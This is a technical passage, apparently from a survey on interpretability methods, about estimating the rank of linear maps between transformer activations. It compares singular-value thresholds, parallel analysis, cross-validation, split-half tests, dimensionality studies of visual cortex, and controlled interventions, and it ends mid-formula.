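They also compare the worst-case errors of different methods on a square matrix. The figures below are in multiples of σ²p per true direction and hold for large matrices with few true directions.

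| Method | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Best possible shrinkage | 2 |
| Cut at 2.309 σ√p | 3 |
| Cut at 2.02 σ√p | 4.26 |
| Truncation at the true rank | 5 |
| Best soft thresholding | 6 |

Knowing the true rank increases the worst-case error, because someone who knows that there are ten true directions keeps all ten, even if the tenth is so weak that its estimate is nearly all noise. At the detection limit, where x is 1, keeping a direction causes an error of 5, while dropping it causes an error of 1. The 2.02 rule, which the statistician Sourav Chatterjee proposed earlier for a much wider range of problems, has the same weakness because it cuts barely above the bulk edge. For strong signals, all these methods except soft thresholding give nearly the same result.

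### Shrinking singular values

A cut either keeps a singular value whole or removes it, while shrinkage reduces each value by an amount that depends on its size. For a square matrix, the best shrinkage rule replaces a singular value y, in noise units, with √(y² − 4) and sets everything below the bulk edge to zero.

In the common example this reduces 110 to 90, which is below the true value of 100 because the estimated direction is tilted away from the true one. Only the part of the true direction that lies along the estimate is worth including, and its size is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The error per direction falls from 2,300 to 1,900.

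For the whole concentrated map, the whitened squared error is about 1,000,000 for the full least-squares fit, 100,000 for a map of zeros, 23,000 for the Gavish–Donoho cut and 19,000 for shrinkage. The best ridge penalty improves on the map of zeros by only about 9%, because it shrinks every direction by about the same factor. Most of the gain comes from treating strong and weak directions differently, and the choice between cutting and shrinking matters much less.

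Shrinkage also reduces the effect of mistakes near the edge. A noise value of 63.6 shrinks to about 7, so it hardly affects the estimate even though it isn't removed. Soft thresholding is cruder because it subtracts the same amount from every value. The best amount to subtract is the bulk edge, which would turn 110 into 47. The method's errors are largest for strong directions, which need little correction.

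### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis counts the singular values that are larger than noise would produce, rather than minimising the error of the estimate. When John Horn introduced it in 1965, he simulated independent data with the same variances as the real data and kept each component whose eigenvalue was above the simulated average. Later versions replace the average with the 95th percentile, or the simulation with the shuffling described earlier.

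Dobriban's proof that shuffling finds the large components assumes that each component affects more than a few variables, because shuffling a column cannot remove a component that lies mostly in that column. This assumption may fail for transformer representations, where a few coordinates are far larger than the others.

The usual procedure compares real and shuffled values rank by rank, which can accept too many directions. In the concentrated map, the eleventh real value is the largest one produced by noise, at almost 63. The eleventh value of a shuffled fit is only about 61, because ten larger noise values come before it. The procedure therefore accepts the eleventh direction, and then dozens more for the same reason. In simulations that *Deterministic parallel analysis* cites, about 65% of the procedure's errors were overestimates. Comparing every real value with the largest shuffled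 one would accept only ten directions here, but that method is more vulnerable to shadowing.

*Deterministic parallel analysis* replaces the shuffling with a calculation. It takes the variance of each column, computes the bulk edge that independent noise with those variances would have, and keeps the values above it. The result is the same every time, and a user can add a margin, such as requiring each value to be at least 5% above the edge. To counter shadowing, a further version subtracts each accepted component before looking for the next. Because subtracting a badly estimated component adds error, the final version accepts only components that improve the estimate, much like the Gavish–Donoho rule. In the paper's assessment, every version except this last one chose too many components on a set of human genetic data.

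Shuffling also fails if the noise is stronger in some rows than in others. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 table contains only noise, with a standard deviation of 10 in one row and 1 elsewhere. The noisy row produces a singular value of about 318. Shuffling within columns scatters that row's entries over all the rows, so the largest shuffled value is only about 66, and the test counts the noisy row as a real component. Hong, Sheng and Dobriban (2020), in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips*, reverse the signs of random entries instead. Each entry stays in place, so the altered table also has a singular value near 318, and the test no longer counts the noisy row. They prove that this controls the false alarm rate for finite samples, even if every entry has a different noise variance. But random signs also destroy correlations between entries, so correlated noise would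 still look like signal.

### ScreeNOT

ScreeNOT extends the Gavish–Donoho threshold to correlated noise. The user supplies the singular values, the dimensions of the matrix and an upper bound k on the true rank, which can be loose. The algorithm then

1. discards the k largest singular values, which may contain signal;
2. estimates what noise would have produced in their place, by extrapolating from the values ranked k + 1 to 2k + 1;
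3. treats the completed list as the noise spectrum, and computes from it the cut with the smallest expected error.

Donoho and colleagues prove that for large matrices of fixed true rank, ScreeNOT's cut is almost always as good as the best cut for that dataset. In their example, a 500 by 500 matrix has true singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the noise in each entry depends partly on the entry above it. With k set to 12, ScreeNOT kept three directions, and an exhaustive search confirmed that three was the best choice, although the true rank was four.

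ScreeNOT predicts poor results if the bound k is large compared with the size of the matrix. The choice of k can also affect which values are treated as noise. In the earlier example of 100 texts with 100 tokens each, dependence within texts produced about a hundred noise values from 90 to 190. With k = 20, ScreeNOT would include most of these values in its noise estimate and place the cut above them. With k = 200, it would discard them all in the first step, treat the ordinary bulk below them as the whole noise spectrum, and then keep the hundred false directions. No method that uses only the singular values can distinguish a single noise value of 110 from a true direction with the same value.

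Donoho and colleagues add that parallel analysis may be better for someone who wants to count significant components and does not care about squared error.

### Bi-cross-validation

Cross-validation chooses a model by predicting data that the fit did not use. For a matrix, Owen and Perry hold out a block of entries, A, and divide the rest into the block B to its right, the block C below it, and the block D diagonally opposite. If the whole matrix and D both have rank k and there is no noise, then

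A = B D⁺ C

where D⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that have none. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) has rank 1, and its first entry is 3 × 4 / 6 = 2.

With noisy data, the method truncates D to rank k before inverting it, then measures the squared error of the predicted A. It repeats this for every block and every candidate rank, and chooses the rank with the smallest total error. This requires no estimate of the noise level, but the noise in A must be independent of the noise elsewhere. A whitened map meets that condition if the original noise was independent and equally strong in every output. The method cannot predict structure confined to a few rows or columns, because holding them out removes that structure from D.

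Holding out small blocks of the matrix tends to give too high a rank, and holding out large blocks tends to give too low a rank. In simulations with 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, holding out half the rows and half the columns matched the best achievable error in all 60 cases.

One of those simulations is close to the common example. The true matrix had 50 equal singular values and a tenth of the squared size of the noise, the same ratio as in the two whitened maps. The best rank was 0, because each true direction had a strength of about 45 in the units of the common example, above the detection limit of 31.6 but below the 55 needed for a direction to be worth keeping. With blocks of 200 by 200, the average chosen rank was 42.6, close to the true 50, but the squared error was the largest of the six methods compared. The rank that best predicts a map can therefore be very different from the one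 that best describes it.

The minimum of the error curve can also be poorly defined. On a table of gene activity from 133 kidney samples, the method gave rank 41, but the curve was already nearly flat at that rank.

### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression limits the rank of a map while fitting it. Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010), in *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices*, minimise

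(squared prediction error) + μ × (rank of the map)

The solution comes directly from the matrix of fitted predictions, XŴ, whose singular values are those of the whitened map. Including a direction lowers the squared error by the square of its singular value and raises the penalty by μ, so the solution includes the directions whose singular values are above √μ.

The method truncates the fitted map after whitening, which ranks directions by how much they move the output. In the earlier example, the map stretches one direction by 5, but this moves the output by only 0.05 because activations hardly vary along that direction. It stretches the other by only 0.1, but this moves the output by 10. Truncating the map to rank 1 without whitening would keep the first direction and lose more than 99.99% of the output variance that the map predicts. Whitening makes the second direction 200 times as strong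 as the first, so truncation keeps the second.

Bunea and colleagues prove that truncating in the whitened metric gives the best fit of any map of the same rank. To do this, a researcher whitens the fitted map, truncates it, and multiplies by the inverse square root of the scatter matrix to return to the original units. Interventions are a partial exception because steering can push activations along directions that ordinary text hardly uses, where a large stretch by the map would matter. However, the data also determine the map least well in those directions.

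To set the penalty, Bunea and colleagues estimate the noise variance S² from the residuals and use

μ = 2S² × (number of outputs + rank of the inputs)

They chose the factor of 2 because it worked best in their simulations. In the common example, the cut √μ is √4,000, or 63.2, which is exactly the bulk edge. Pure noise would exceed it about one time in six. Their proof that the method finds the exact rank requires every true whitened value to be more than twice the cut, or about 126 here. The concentrated map's ten values are only 100, so the proof doesn't cover them, although the rule would normally find all ten.

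One set of simulations had 100 samples, 25 inputs, 25 outputs and a true rank of 10. With moderate signals and weakly or moderately correlated inputs, the method found the correct rank every time. With the weakest signals, the median estimate was 9 for nearly uncorrelated inputs and 6 for strongly correlated ones. A popular alternative, which penalises the sum of the singular values, typically gave ranks from 12 to 20 when tuned for prediction.

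### Thresholds on trained weight matrices

*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) tests such cuts on three small image classifiers, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), LeNet and AlexNet, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). It treats each weight matrix as signal plus independent noise, where the noise is the randomness left from initialisation and training.

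Their cut is the bulk edge plus a small margin for fluctuations in the largest singular value produced by noise. They preferred it to the Gavish–Donoho cut because finite matrices can produce false signals, but for matrices of this size the Gavish–Donoho cut is higher and so admits fewer of them. They estimated the noise level in two ways, by matching the middle 60% of the singular values to those expected from noise and by fitting the noise curve to a smoothed histogram.

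The two estimates usually gave similar counts of signal directions. In the first layer of the MLP, which has 1,024 singular values, the counts were 51 and 47 after training on MNIST, and 226 and 260 after training on CIFAR-10, where the noise curve fitted less well. Truncating all layers of the CIFAR-10 LeNet gave 76.3% accuracy with either estimate. A competing compression method reached 72.6% while compressing the network less.

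Nishikawa and colleagues also scored each cut by how closely the retained singular vectors should match the true ones. As they varied the number of directions kept, this score correlated with test accuracy at 0.85 to 0.93. However, the score comes from the same noise model as the cut, so it cannot test whether that model is right.

A more direct test is to remove the singular values inside the noise bulk. For the MLP on MNIST, this reduced accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%, more than tripling the error rate, so some of what was removed as noise was evidently useful. The networks were also favourable cases, chosen because earlier tests had rejected heavy-tailed spectra for them. Larger networks often fit the noise curve less well.

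### Diffuse maps

All these methods are designed for a few strong directions in noise, and the diffuse map has none. Its largest fitted singular value is about 66, which is below the Gavish–Donoho cut of 73 at the correct noise level, so the estimated rank is 0. Estimating the noise from the median singular value raises the cut slightly, because the diffuse structure raises the whole bulk. The median rises from 25.5 to about 26.9, which raises the estimated noise level from 1 to 1.05 and the cut to about 77.

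| Rule | Concentrated map (true rank 10) | Diffuse map (true rank 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of squared size | 496 | 510 |
| Reduced-rank regression, cut at 63.2 | 10 | about 11 |
| Gavish–Donoho, known noise | 10 | 0 |
| Gavish–Donoho, median | 10 | 0 |

Reduced-rank regression gives almost the same rank for both maps. In the diffuse map, the eleven directions it selects are only the top of a slightly raised bulk, and a new sample would produce a different eleven. Step-by-step parallel analysis would keep most of the diffuse map's directions, but it also kept dozens of noise directions in the concentrated map.

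The median rule can miss even a strong diffuse relation. If the thousand true singular values were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the map would explain a fifth of the output variance. The median would rise to about 55 and the cut to about 157, but the largest fitted value would be only about 99, so the rule would return rank 0. Residuals exclude everything the map predicts, so a noise estimate based on them would stay at 1. That would put the cut at 73, with about 250 directions above it.

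For the original diffuse map, the best truncated estimate has rank 0, because keeping any of the top directions would add more error than it removed. An estimated rank of 0 is not evidence that the map is zero or that its true rank is low. Owen and Perry's weakest simulation had 50 equal directions, all below the detection limit, and every method they compared returned rank 0.

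## How can one test whether the weak directions are real?

The singular values of a single fit are not enough to distinguish a strong noise direction from a true one. Refitting the map on other data helps because a true relation, unlike estimation error, recurs in new texts. Several tests use this difference, though the easiest ones give the weakest evidence.

### Bootstrap stability

The bootstrap needs no new data. A researcher repeatedly draws 10,000 pairs with replacement from the original 10,000, so that some pairs appear several times and others not at all, and refits the map to each sample. Directions that barely change between refits count as stable. Researchers already use stability to choose directions for steering. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) steer a language model towards Hindi or Spanish. They compute the main directions in which its activations differ between English and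 the target language, then intervene at the layers where these directions are strongest and most stable.

However, bootstrap refits agree more than they should because they share noise. Each refit equals the original fit, which already contains noise, plus some resampling error. Even if there is no true relation, the entries of two refits have a correlation of nearly 0.5. In the common example, the inner product of two refits (the sum of the products of their matching entries) would be about 120, of which only 10 comes from the true map.

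Bootstrap intervals for singular values are also an unreliable test. Singular values can't be negative, so the interval excludes zero even for the 500th singular value of pure noise. Resampling also adds noise, which can push the whole interval above the singular value from the original fit.

Comparing directions one at a time can make stable structure look unstable. The concentrated map has ten equal singular values, so its ten estimated directions mix from refit to refit, although the space they span is stable. It is better to compare whole subspaces by their overlap, which is the average squared length of one subspace's orthonormal basis vectors after projection onto the other. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. That average is 0.01 for 10 directions out of 1,000 but 0.9 for 900, so a high overlap between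 large subspaces is not in itself evidence of real structure.

The diffuse map would fail any test of this kind because all its singular values are equal, which makes its "top ten" directions arbitrary even with unlimited data. A subspace that recurs on independent data far more than expected by chance is real, but an unstable one may be either noise or part of a true map whose directions are about equally strong.

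### Sample-size sweeps

A sweep fits the same map to more and more data. To keep the singular values comparable, the researcher whitens each fit and divides by √n, where n is the number of pairs. The values are then in the units of the true map. The random-matrix formulas give these results for the common example:

| Pairs | Largest value, noise alone | Concentrated map's ten values | Largest value, diffuse map |
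|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| 40,000 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 160,000 | 0.16 | 1.01 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

Singular values that come from noise halve each time the amount of data quadruples, while real ones level off. The concentrated map's values are close to their final level by 10,000 pairs, but the diffuse map needs far more data. Up to 40,000 pairs, its largest singular value falls almost as fast as noise would. With a million pairs, all thousand of its values lie between about 0.06 and 0.15 and are clearly distinguishable from noise.

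According to Chun and colleagues, researchers who measure the dimensionality of activations commonly subsample their data, plot the result against sample size, and check by eye whether the curve levels off. If it doesn't, some extrapolate. For a map, the total squared size is easier to extrapolate than any single value. In the common example, noise adds 1,000,000/n to this total, where n is the number of pairs, so the total is about 210 with 5,000 pairs and 110 with 10,000. Doubling the second total and subtracting the first cancels the noise and leaves 10, the squared size of the true map.

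The sweep has to add new texts, not only more tokens from the same texts. Errors shared by tokens in a text do not shrink as that text contributes more tokens, so their singular values would level off like those of real directions.

### Split-half agreement

The extrapolation above is almost the same calculation as a simpler one. Fit one map, A, to half of the data and another, B, to the other half. Each equals the true map W plus its own error, so their inner product is

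⟨A, B⟩ = |W|² + ⟨W, E₁⟩ + ⟨W, E₂⟩ + ⟨E₁, E₂⟩

where |W|² is the squared size of the true map. The two errors come from different data, so the last three terms average to zero. The squared size of a single fit, by contrast, contains |E|², which is always positive.

In the common example, each half has 5,000 pairs, and each entry of a half's fit has an error of about 0.016. The products of the two halves' errors, summed over a million entries, have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.25. The products of the errors with the true map add very little to this spread. The inner product of the two fits is therefore about 10, with a standard error of about 0.25, for both the concentrated and the diffuse map.

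Even for the diffuse map, which has no detectable directions, the inner product is about 40 standard errors above zero. An inner product near zero would mean that the true map's squared size is below about 0.5, or 0.05% of the output variance.

Real inputs vary more along some directions than others, so the raw inner product would give too much weight to directions along which activations hardly vary. To correct for this, one can apply both maps to a third set of inputs and average the dot product of their predictions. This average estimates how much output variance the true map explains.

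In practice, researchers usually agree that the strong part of a map is real and dispute only the weak part. Suppose the true map also has ten singular values of 10. A researcher can split the data into thirds, find the strong directions in one third, remove them from the maps fitted to the other two, and take the inner product of what is left. Removing only the strong output directions would leave a residue of about 3, because the estimates of those directions are slightly off, and the researcher could mistake this residue for weak structure. Removing the strong input directions as well reduces it to below 0.1. The weak part's squared size of 10 is then much larger than both the residue and the standard error of about 0.4.

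How the researcher splits the data matters even more. In the earlier example of 100 texts with 100 correlated tokens each, if tokens from every text go into both halves, the halves share part of their error, and the inner product comes out about 60 too high, six times the true value. Assigning each whole text to one half prevents this.

The same method works for other kinds of map. For an averaged Jacobian, the researcher averages over two separate sets of prompts and compares the results. For a weight update, the researcher compares two training runs that start from the same base model but use different data and random seeds. If the runs agree, this shows that the shared part of the update is not due to chance. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because two runs may reach equally good solutions through different changes.

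Split-half agreement can't distinguish computation from other systematic effects present in both halves, such as an effect of token position. It can also yield an estimated rank of 10 whether the map's true rank is 10 or 1,000.

### Cross-validated spectra

To find out how the strength is distributed, a researcher can take the directions from one half and measure them in the other. If the singular value decomposition of A gives output directions uᵢ and input directions vᵢ, the cross-validated value of direction i is

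cᵢ = uᵢᵀ B vᵢ

Cross-validation can test whether a weak direction is real. An ordinary singular value is never negative, so noise always inflates it, whereas a cross-validated value can have either sign and averages zero if the direction is noise. Bonner Lab's *Dealing with noisy data*, a tutorial for neuroscientists, recommends cross-validation because there is no guarantee that strong components are signal and weak ones noise.

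When each whitened half has 5,000 pairs, the concentrated map gives ten values near 0.8. The other 990 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.014. The ten values are below their true value of 1 because the directions from the first half are tilted away from the true directions.

For the diffuse map, the values decline from about 0.04 to zero. Each has a standard error of 0.014, so even the largest are only marginally convincing individually. Averaging them in groups of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.0014, so the strongest group, at about 0.04, is nearly 30 standard errors above zero. Most of the other groups are also clearly positive. The researcher can conclude that the signal is spread over hundreds of directions, but can't identify any single direction as real.

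The shape of the cross-validated spectrum is misleading, though, because it slopes from 0.04 to zero while the true spectrum is flat at 0.1. The cross-validated spectrum shows that there is signal at a given rank, but its values are not estimates of the true singular values.

### The dispute over mouse visual cortex

Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, analysed recordings of about 10,000 neurons at a time in awake mice that saw about 2,800 natural images twice each. A neuron's response to the same image varies between showings, so ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) mixes the response to the image with random variation. Their method, cross-validated PCA, takes the principal directions from the first showing. Along each direction, it multiplies the first response to each image by the second and averages the products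 over images, so that independent noise cancels.

They found that the variance of the nth direction was proportional to 1/n. The hundredth direction has a hundredth of the first one's variance, and the signal fades without a clear cut-off. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the pattern persisted when the team removed it from the images. They explained the pattern as a compromise between carrying information and keeping responses smooth. A population of neurons carries the most information if its responses spread evenly over many directions. But if the variance falls more slowly than about 1/n, the responses are no longer smooth, and two nearly identical images can evoke very different activity. An exponent of 1 would put the mouse cortex at that boundary. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* applied the same method to macaques and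 also found an exponent close to 1, though from only 166 neurons.

Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed that cross-validated PCA is biased even with unlimited images. The method removes noise from the measured variances by multiplying responses from separate showings. But it estimates the directions from a single showing, so they are the principal directions of signal and noise combined.

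For example, suppose the signal has variance 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and the noise has variance 3 along the diagonal between them. The leading direction of the total variance is then tilted by 22.5 degrees from the first axis. The signal variances along the two estimated directions are 3.56 and 1.44 instead of 4 and 1. Their sum is correct, but the spectrum is too flat. With unlimited data, a tilt can never make the spectrum steeper than the true one, so it biases the estimate towards high dimensionality.

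Pospisil and Pillow estimate the eigenvalues without estimating directions. They estimate the sum of the eigenvalues, the sum of their squares, the sum of their cubes and so on, then look for a spectrum that has these sums. To estimate the sum of squares, for example, they multiply a covariance estimate from one image by an estimate from another, and each estimate combines two showings of its image. No measurement's noise is multiplied by itself, so every sum is correct on average. They tested their method and cross-validated PCA on simulated data that resembled the recordings but had a known power law. Their method recovered the true exponents, while cross-validated PCA gave exponents that were too low.

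A broken power law matched the sums from the seven real recordings, with an exponent of about 0.5 for roughly the first ten directions and 1.2 for the rest. No single power law matched them. Under the broken power law, 357 directions hold 75% of the signal variance, compared with 902 under the 1/n law. Yet the participation ratio is 1.68 times higher than the 1/n law implies, because the first ten directions are more equal in strength. The preprint concludes from this ratio that the dimensionality is higher than previously thought, but the abstract of the published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), calls the representation substantially lower-dimensional.

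In both analyses, hundreds of weak directions carry signal, but the estimated amount differs. The new exponent for the tail is less certain than the existence of the bias it corrects. Strong directions dominate the sums of high powers, so these sums constrain the tail only weakly, and the estimate assumes that the tail follows a power law.

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, looked much further down the spectrum, using brain scans of people who each viewed about 10,000 images several times. They found matching directions in two sets of responses to training images, then measured how strongly the two sets varied together along these directions for held-out images. To reach directions too weak to detect individually, they averaged over groups of neighbouring ranks, with wider groups further down. The signal followed a power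 law over nearly four orders of magnitude of rank and was about ten times the highest values from 5,000 repetitions with shuffled image labels.

They also varied the number of images. The measurements were least reliable near the highest rank that the number of images allowed, but the same ranks became much more reliable with more images, as expected if the directions are real. Comparing different subjects gave a similar spectrum over about two orders of magnitude, so random variation in one person's responses cannot explain it. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* reports power-law signal along more than a thousand dimensions in mice as well as humans.

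The exponent is harder to interpret. Gauthaman and colleagues caution that it depends on the estimator, so their value of about 1.6 is not comparable with the mouse figures. They also found a similar slope in a frontal brain region where the signal was about ten times weaker. They take this as a sign that the structure extends beyond visual cortex, but the method may account for part of the resemblance, because even a flat spectrum can appear to slope after cross-validation.

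Pospisil and Pillow's approach can also be adapted to a fitted map. If one fits four maps, A, B, C and D, to separate quarters of the data, the sum of the diagonal entries of AᵀBCᵀD is an unbiased estimate of the sum of the fourth powers of the true singular values, which is needed to compute the participation ratio. In the common example, the concentrated map gives an estimate of 10 with a standard error of about 0.5. The square of the total size is 100, and dividing it by this estimate gives the correct participation ratio of 10. For the diffuse map, the true sum is 0.1 and the standard error is about 0.45, so the test typically rules out a participation ratio below about 100 but can't distinguish 200 from 1,000. Subtracting the noise contribution by formula is more precise, but it requires an accurate noise level, which this method does not need.

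### Held-out error at each rank

A more familiar test is to truncate the fitted map to each rank in turn and measure its prediction error on new data. Suppose a researcher fits the concentrated map to 10,000 pairs and tests it on 2,000 others. The squared error per pair falls from 1,010 at rank 0 to about 1,002 at rank 10, then rises to 1,111 at full rank. For the diffuse map, the error rises from rank 0 onward.

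The curve needs standard errors, but those computed separately at each rank are too large for comparing ranks. With 2,000 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.0 at any single rank but only about 0.17 for the difference between rank 0 and rank 10. The difference is less uncertain because the errors at both ranks share the same noisy outputs, so they rise and fall together. With several tokens per text, the researcher should average the differences within each text before computing a standard error. A common convention picks the smallest rank whose error is within one standard error of the minimum. This deliberately favours low ranks, so it is a poor basis for claiming that the rank is low.

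If adding a direction lowers the error, the direction is real. If adding it raises the error, the direction may be noise, or it may be real but badly estimated. To distinguish these cases, one can use the test data to regress the actual outputs on the map's predictions along that direction. A slope of 1 means the map's estimate of the direction's strength is correct, and a slope of 0 means the direction is noise. Including the direction at full strength reduces the error only if the slope is above one half.

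For example, the Gavish–Donoho cut discards a true direction with a singular value of 0.5. On new data, that direction has a slope of about 0.43 with a standard error of 0.03, so it is clearly real. Shrinking it to 43% of its fitted strength would improve predictions.

Researchers can also refit the map at each rank instead of truncating the full one. The two methods give the same result for whitened least squares, but the difference can be large for maps trained in other ways. For the lenses of Pettyjohn and colleagues, truncating to rank 64 did far more damage than training at that rank. The damage is evidence that the weak directions of the full matrix contributed to its performance, and the success of the lens trained at low rank is evidence that the task doesn't need them. Both can be true, so a paper that reports only one experiment leaves the other question open.

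### Interventions with matched controls

To test whether the network uses a weak direction, researchers intervene in the running model, because predicting new activations well does not establish this. They can replace part of the model's computation with the fitted map, with and without its weak directions, or delete those directions from the activations and measure the effect on the model's answers.

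Deletion needs controls, because removing 990 of 1,000 directions from an activation would severely impair almost any model, whether the map that picked them out was accurate or pure noise. One control deletes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. This comparison may still be unfair, because activations vary far more along some directions than others, so two deletions of equal rank can change the activations by very different amounts. A second control changes the activations by the same total amount as the original deletion, but in random directions. If deleting the disputed directions does more damage than either control, the model probably depends on them specifically.

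*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) uses controls of this kind. The study computes the covariance between token positions at each layer of language models as they read multiple-choice questions. This covariance describes how similar a model's activations are at different places in the prompt. The effective rank of the covariance matrix, computed from the entropy of its eigenvalues, drops to a minimum in an early or middle layer and then rises. Eliasof calls the minimum a bottleneck and proposes that the model compresses the prompt there before comparing the answers.

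To test this, Eliasof kept only the strongest 25% or 50% of the token-position directions at a layer. The three controls were a projection onto random directions, a projection onto a random subset of token positions, and Gaussian noise. For each prompt and layer, Eliasof scaled each control to change the activations by as much as the truncation did. The experiment covered two models, three sets of questions, 200 prompts per combination and five layers around the bottleneck, for 48,000 evaluations in all.

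Keeping only 25% of the directions at the bottleneck reduced accuracy by 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 10.5). But truncation beat all the controls on the behavioural measure in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model, question set and rank, so the drop is less convincing evidence that the weaker directions matter than it appears on its own.

The study also measured damage to the model's later geometry as a drop in the ratio of the covariance between answer options to the covariance within each option. Truncation reduced this ratio more than either projection did. It did slightly less damage than Gaussian noise when it kept 25% of the directions, and about the same when it kept 50%. The bottleneck layer itself was not especially sensitive either. In a separate sweep over layers, the greatest damage occurred within one layer of the bottleneck in only 1 of 12 combinations.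 Eliasof therefore claims only that the region around the bottleneck contributes to the later geometry, and leaves open which directions matter.

These truncations act on token positions, not on the singular directions of a learned map, so the figures are not evidence about the rank of such maps. They do show how much weaker an accuracy loss can become as evidence once it is compared with equal-sized controls. Deleted directions may still have been useful even if removing them does no more damage than adding Gaussian noise. The noise may do as much damage for different reasons, since it also disturbs the strong directions and can push activations into states the model never normally reaches.

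Replacing information gave clearer results than deleting it. Eliasof changed one answer option to a different text with the same number of tokens, copied the activations for that option into the original prompt, and tested whether the model then preferred the new text. The effect was reliably larger than in the controls in 70 of 72 comparisons. At the bottleneck, the new text became the model's top choice in about 10% of cases.

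A similar exchange could test the weak directions of a map. A researcher would replace an activation's component along the disputed input directions with the same component from another text. They would then compare the actual change in the later layer with the change predicted by the weak part of the map. If the weak part is only estimation noise, the two changes should be unrelated, even if the swap has a large effect on the model. A clear correlation would be evidence that the network carries information along those directions in the way the map describes.

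## What else can raise the rank besides noise and distributed computation?

A high rank that persists with more data and recurs in both halves of a dataset can have causes other than one computation spread over many directions. It may come from mixing contexts that the network handles differently, or from information that a layer merely copies. It may also come from the coordinates in which a model stores its activations, or from an unintended difference between two sets of prompts.

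### Averaging over contexts

Suppose part of a network has four input directions, and each maps to its own output direction in every context. The singular values in any one context are 8, 4, 2 and 1, but the context determines which direction has which value. The first direction might have the 8 in a text about cooking, and the third might have it in a text about law. The stable rank in each context is 85/64, or about 1.3. If all the orderings are equally common, each direction's value averages (8 + 4 + 2 + 1)/4 = 3.75 across contexts, so the average map has four equal singular values and a stable rank of 4.

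Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version of this. They take singular values that fall exponentially, sⱼ = e^(−βj), and put them on the diagonal of a matrix S. Each context i has its own random permutation Pᵢ, which shuffles the diagonal:

Xᵢ = U Pᵢ S Pᵢᵀ Vᵀ

Every Xᵢ has the same steep spectrum. Because all the matrices share U and V, averaging them just averages their shuffled diagonals. As the number of contexts grows, each diagonal entry approaches the mean singular value s̄, and the average approaches s̄UVᵀ, which has a flat spectrum. With β = 1 and 1,000 directions, each matrix has a stable rank of about 1.2, but the limiting average has a stable rank of 1,000.

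The average is also smaller than the matrices that went into it. In the four-direction example, its squared size is 56, compared with 85 in each context. With 1,000 directions and β = 1, its squared size is only about 0.2% of a single matrix's. Comparing these sizes is therefore an easy way to check how much the contexts differ. If the average is much smaller than a typical matrix, they differ greatly, and the rank of the average may be a poor guide to any of them.

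A regression that pools different kinds of text has the same problem. The diffuse map in the common example could be the average of ten maps, one for each of ten equally common kinds of text. Each map would have a hundred singular values of 1, in directions the other maps don't use. The pooled map would have rank 1,000 even with unlimited data, but no text would use more than 100 directions. A researcher who collected 10,000 pairs from one kind of text could detect its directions, which are as strong as those of the concentrated map.

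Averaging can also lower the rank. In another example from Ostrow and colleagues, two directions are equally strong in every context, but the response along the second has a random sign. The second direction cancels out in the average, so the average has rank 1.

### Strength and consistency

The averaged Jacobian in a Jacobian lens combines responses at many later token positions as well as in many contexts. Ostrow and colleagues show that its strength along any input direction is a product of three factors:

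strength = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

The magnitude is the average size of the network's response to a small push along that direction. A lag is the number of tokens between the push and the response. The lag coherence is the fraction of the response that remains after averaging over lags within a context, and the context coherence is the fraction of that remaining response that is left after averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1.

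A direction with a magnitude of 10 and coherences of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 2 in the averaged map, the same as a direction with a magnitude of 2 and perfect coherence. Some of the averaged map's weak directions may therefore have effects that are strong in every context but inconsistent from one to the next.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the decomposition on a prediction task with hidden variables that each move around a ring of eight positions. One version had three variables of the same magnitude, but one tended to stay still, one to move a quarter turn per token and one to move half a turn. The theory gives them lag coherences of 1, 0.35 and 0.24, respectively. In transformers trained on the task, the averaged Jacobian ranked the variables in this order in every run at the first layer and all but one at the second.

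Averaging across contexts can flatten the spectrum without lowering coherence. In the permutation construction, each input direction always produces a response in the same output direction, so every singular direction has a context coherence of 1. The spectrum is flat because the response magnitudes even out when averaged across contexts.

Ostrow and colleagues also compared average and individual Jacobians in four language models: Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, they computed 768 Jacobians from the middle block to the last, using 96 short texts that included encyclopedia articles in six languages, computer code and recipes. They plotted the top 100 singular values of each Jacobian and of the average as points in two dimensions, and made similar plots for the singular directions. The plots illustrate their warning about averages, but do not establish that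 averaging raised the rank in these models, because they leave out the weaker directions and don't measure effective rank. Computing the participation ratio of each Jacobian and of the average would directly test whether it did.

### The identity component

A transformer block adds its output f(x) to the residual stream x, so the activation after the block is x + f(x). The linear map W from the activation before the block to the activation after it is therefore the identity matrix I, which has full rank, plus the best linear approximation of f.

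Suppose a block doubles ten directions of a 1,000-dimensional stream and leaves the others unchanged. W then has ten singular values of 2 and 990 of 1, which gives a participation ratio of 923 and a stable rank of 258. W − I has only ten non-zero singular values. Truncating W to rank 10 would do great damage, but only because it would delete the 990 directions that the block copies.

The copy persists across several layers. Two linear layers with residual connections compute

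(I + W₂)(I + W₁) = I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁

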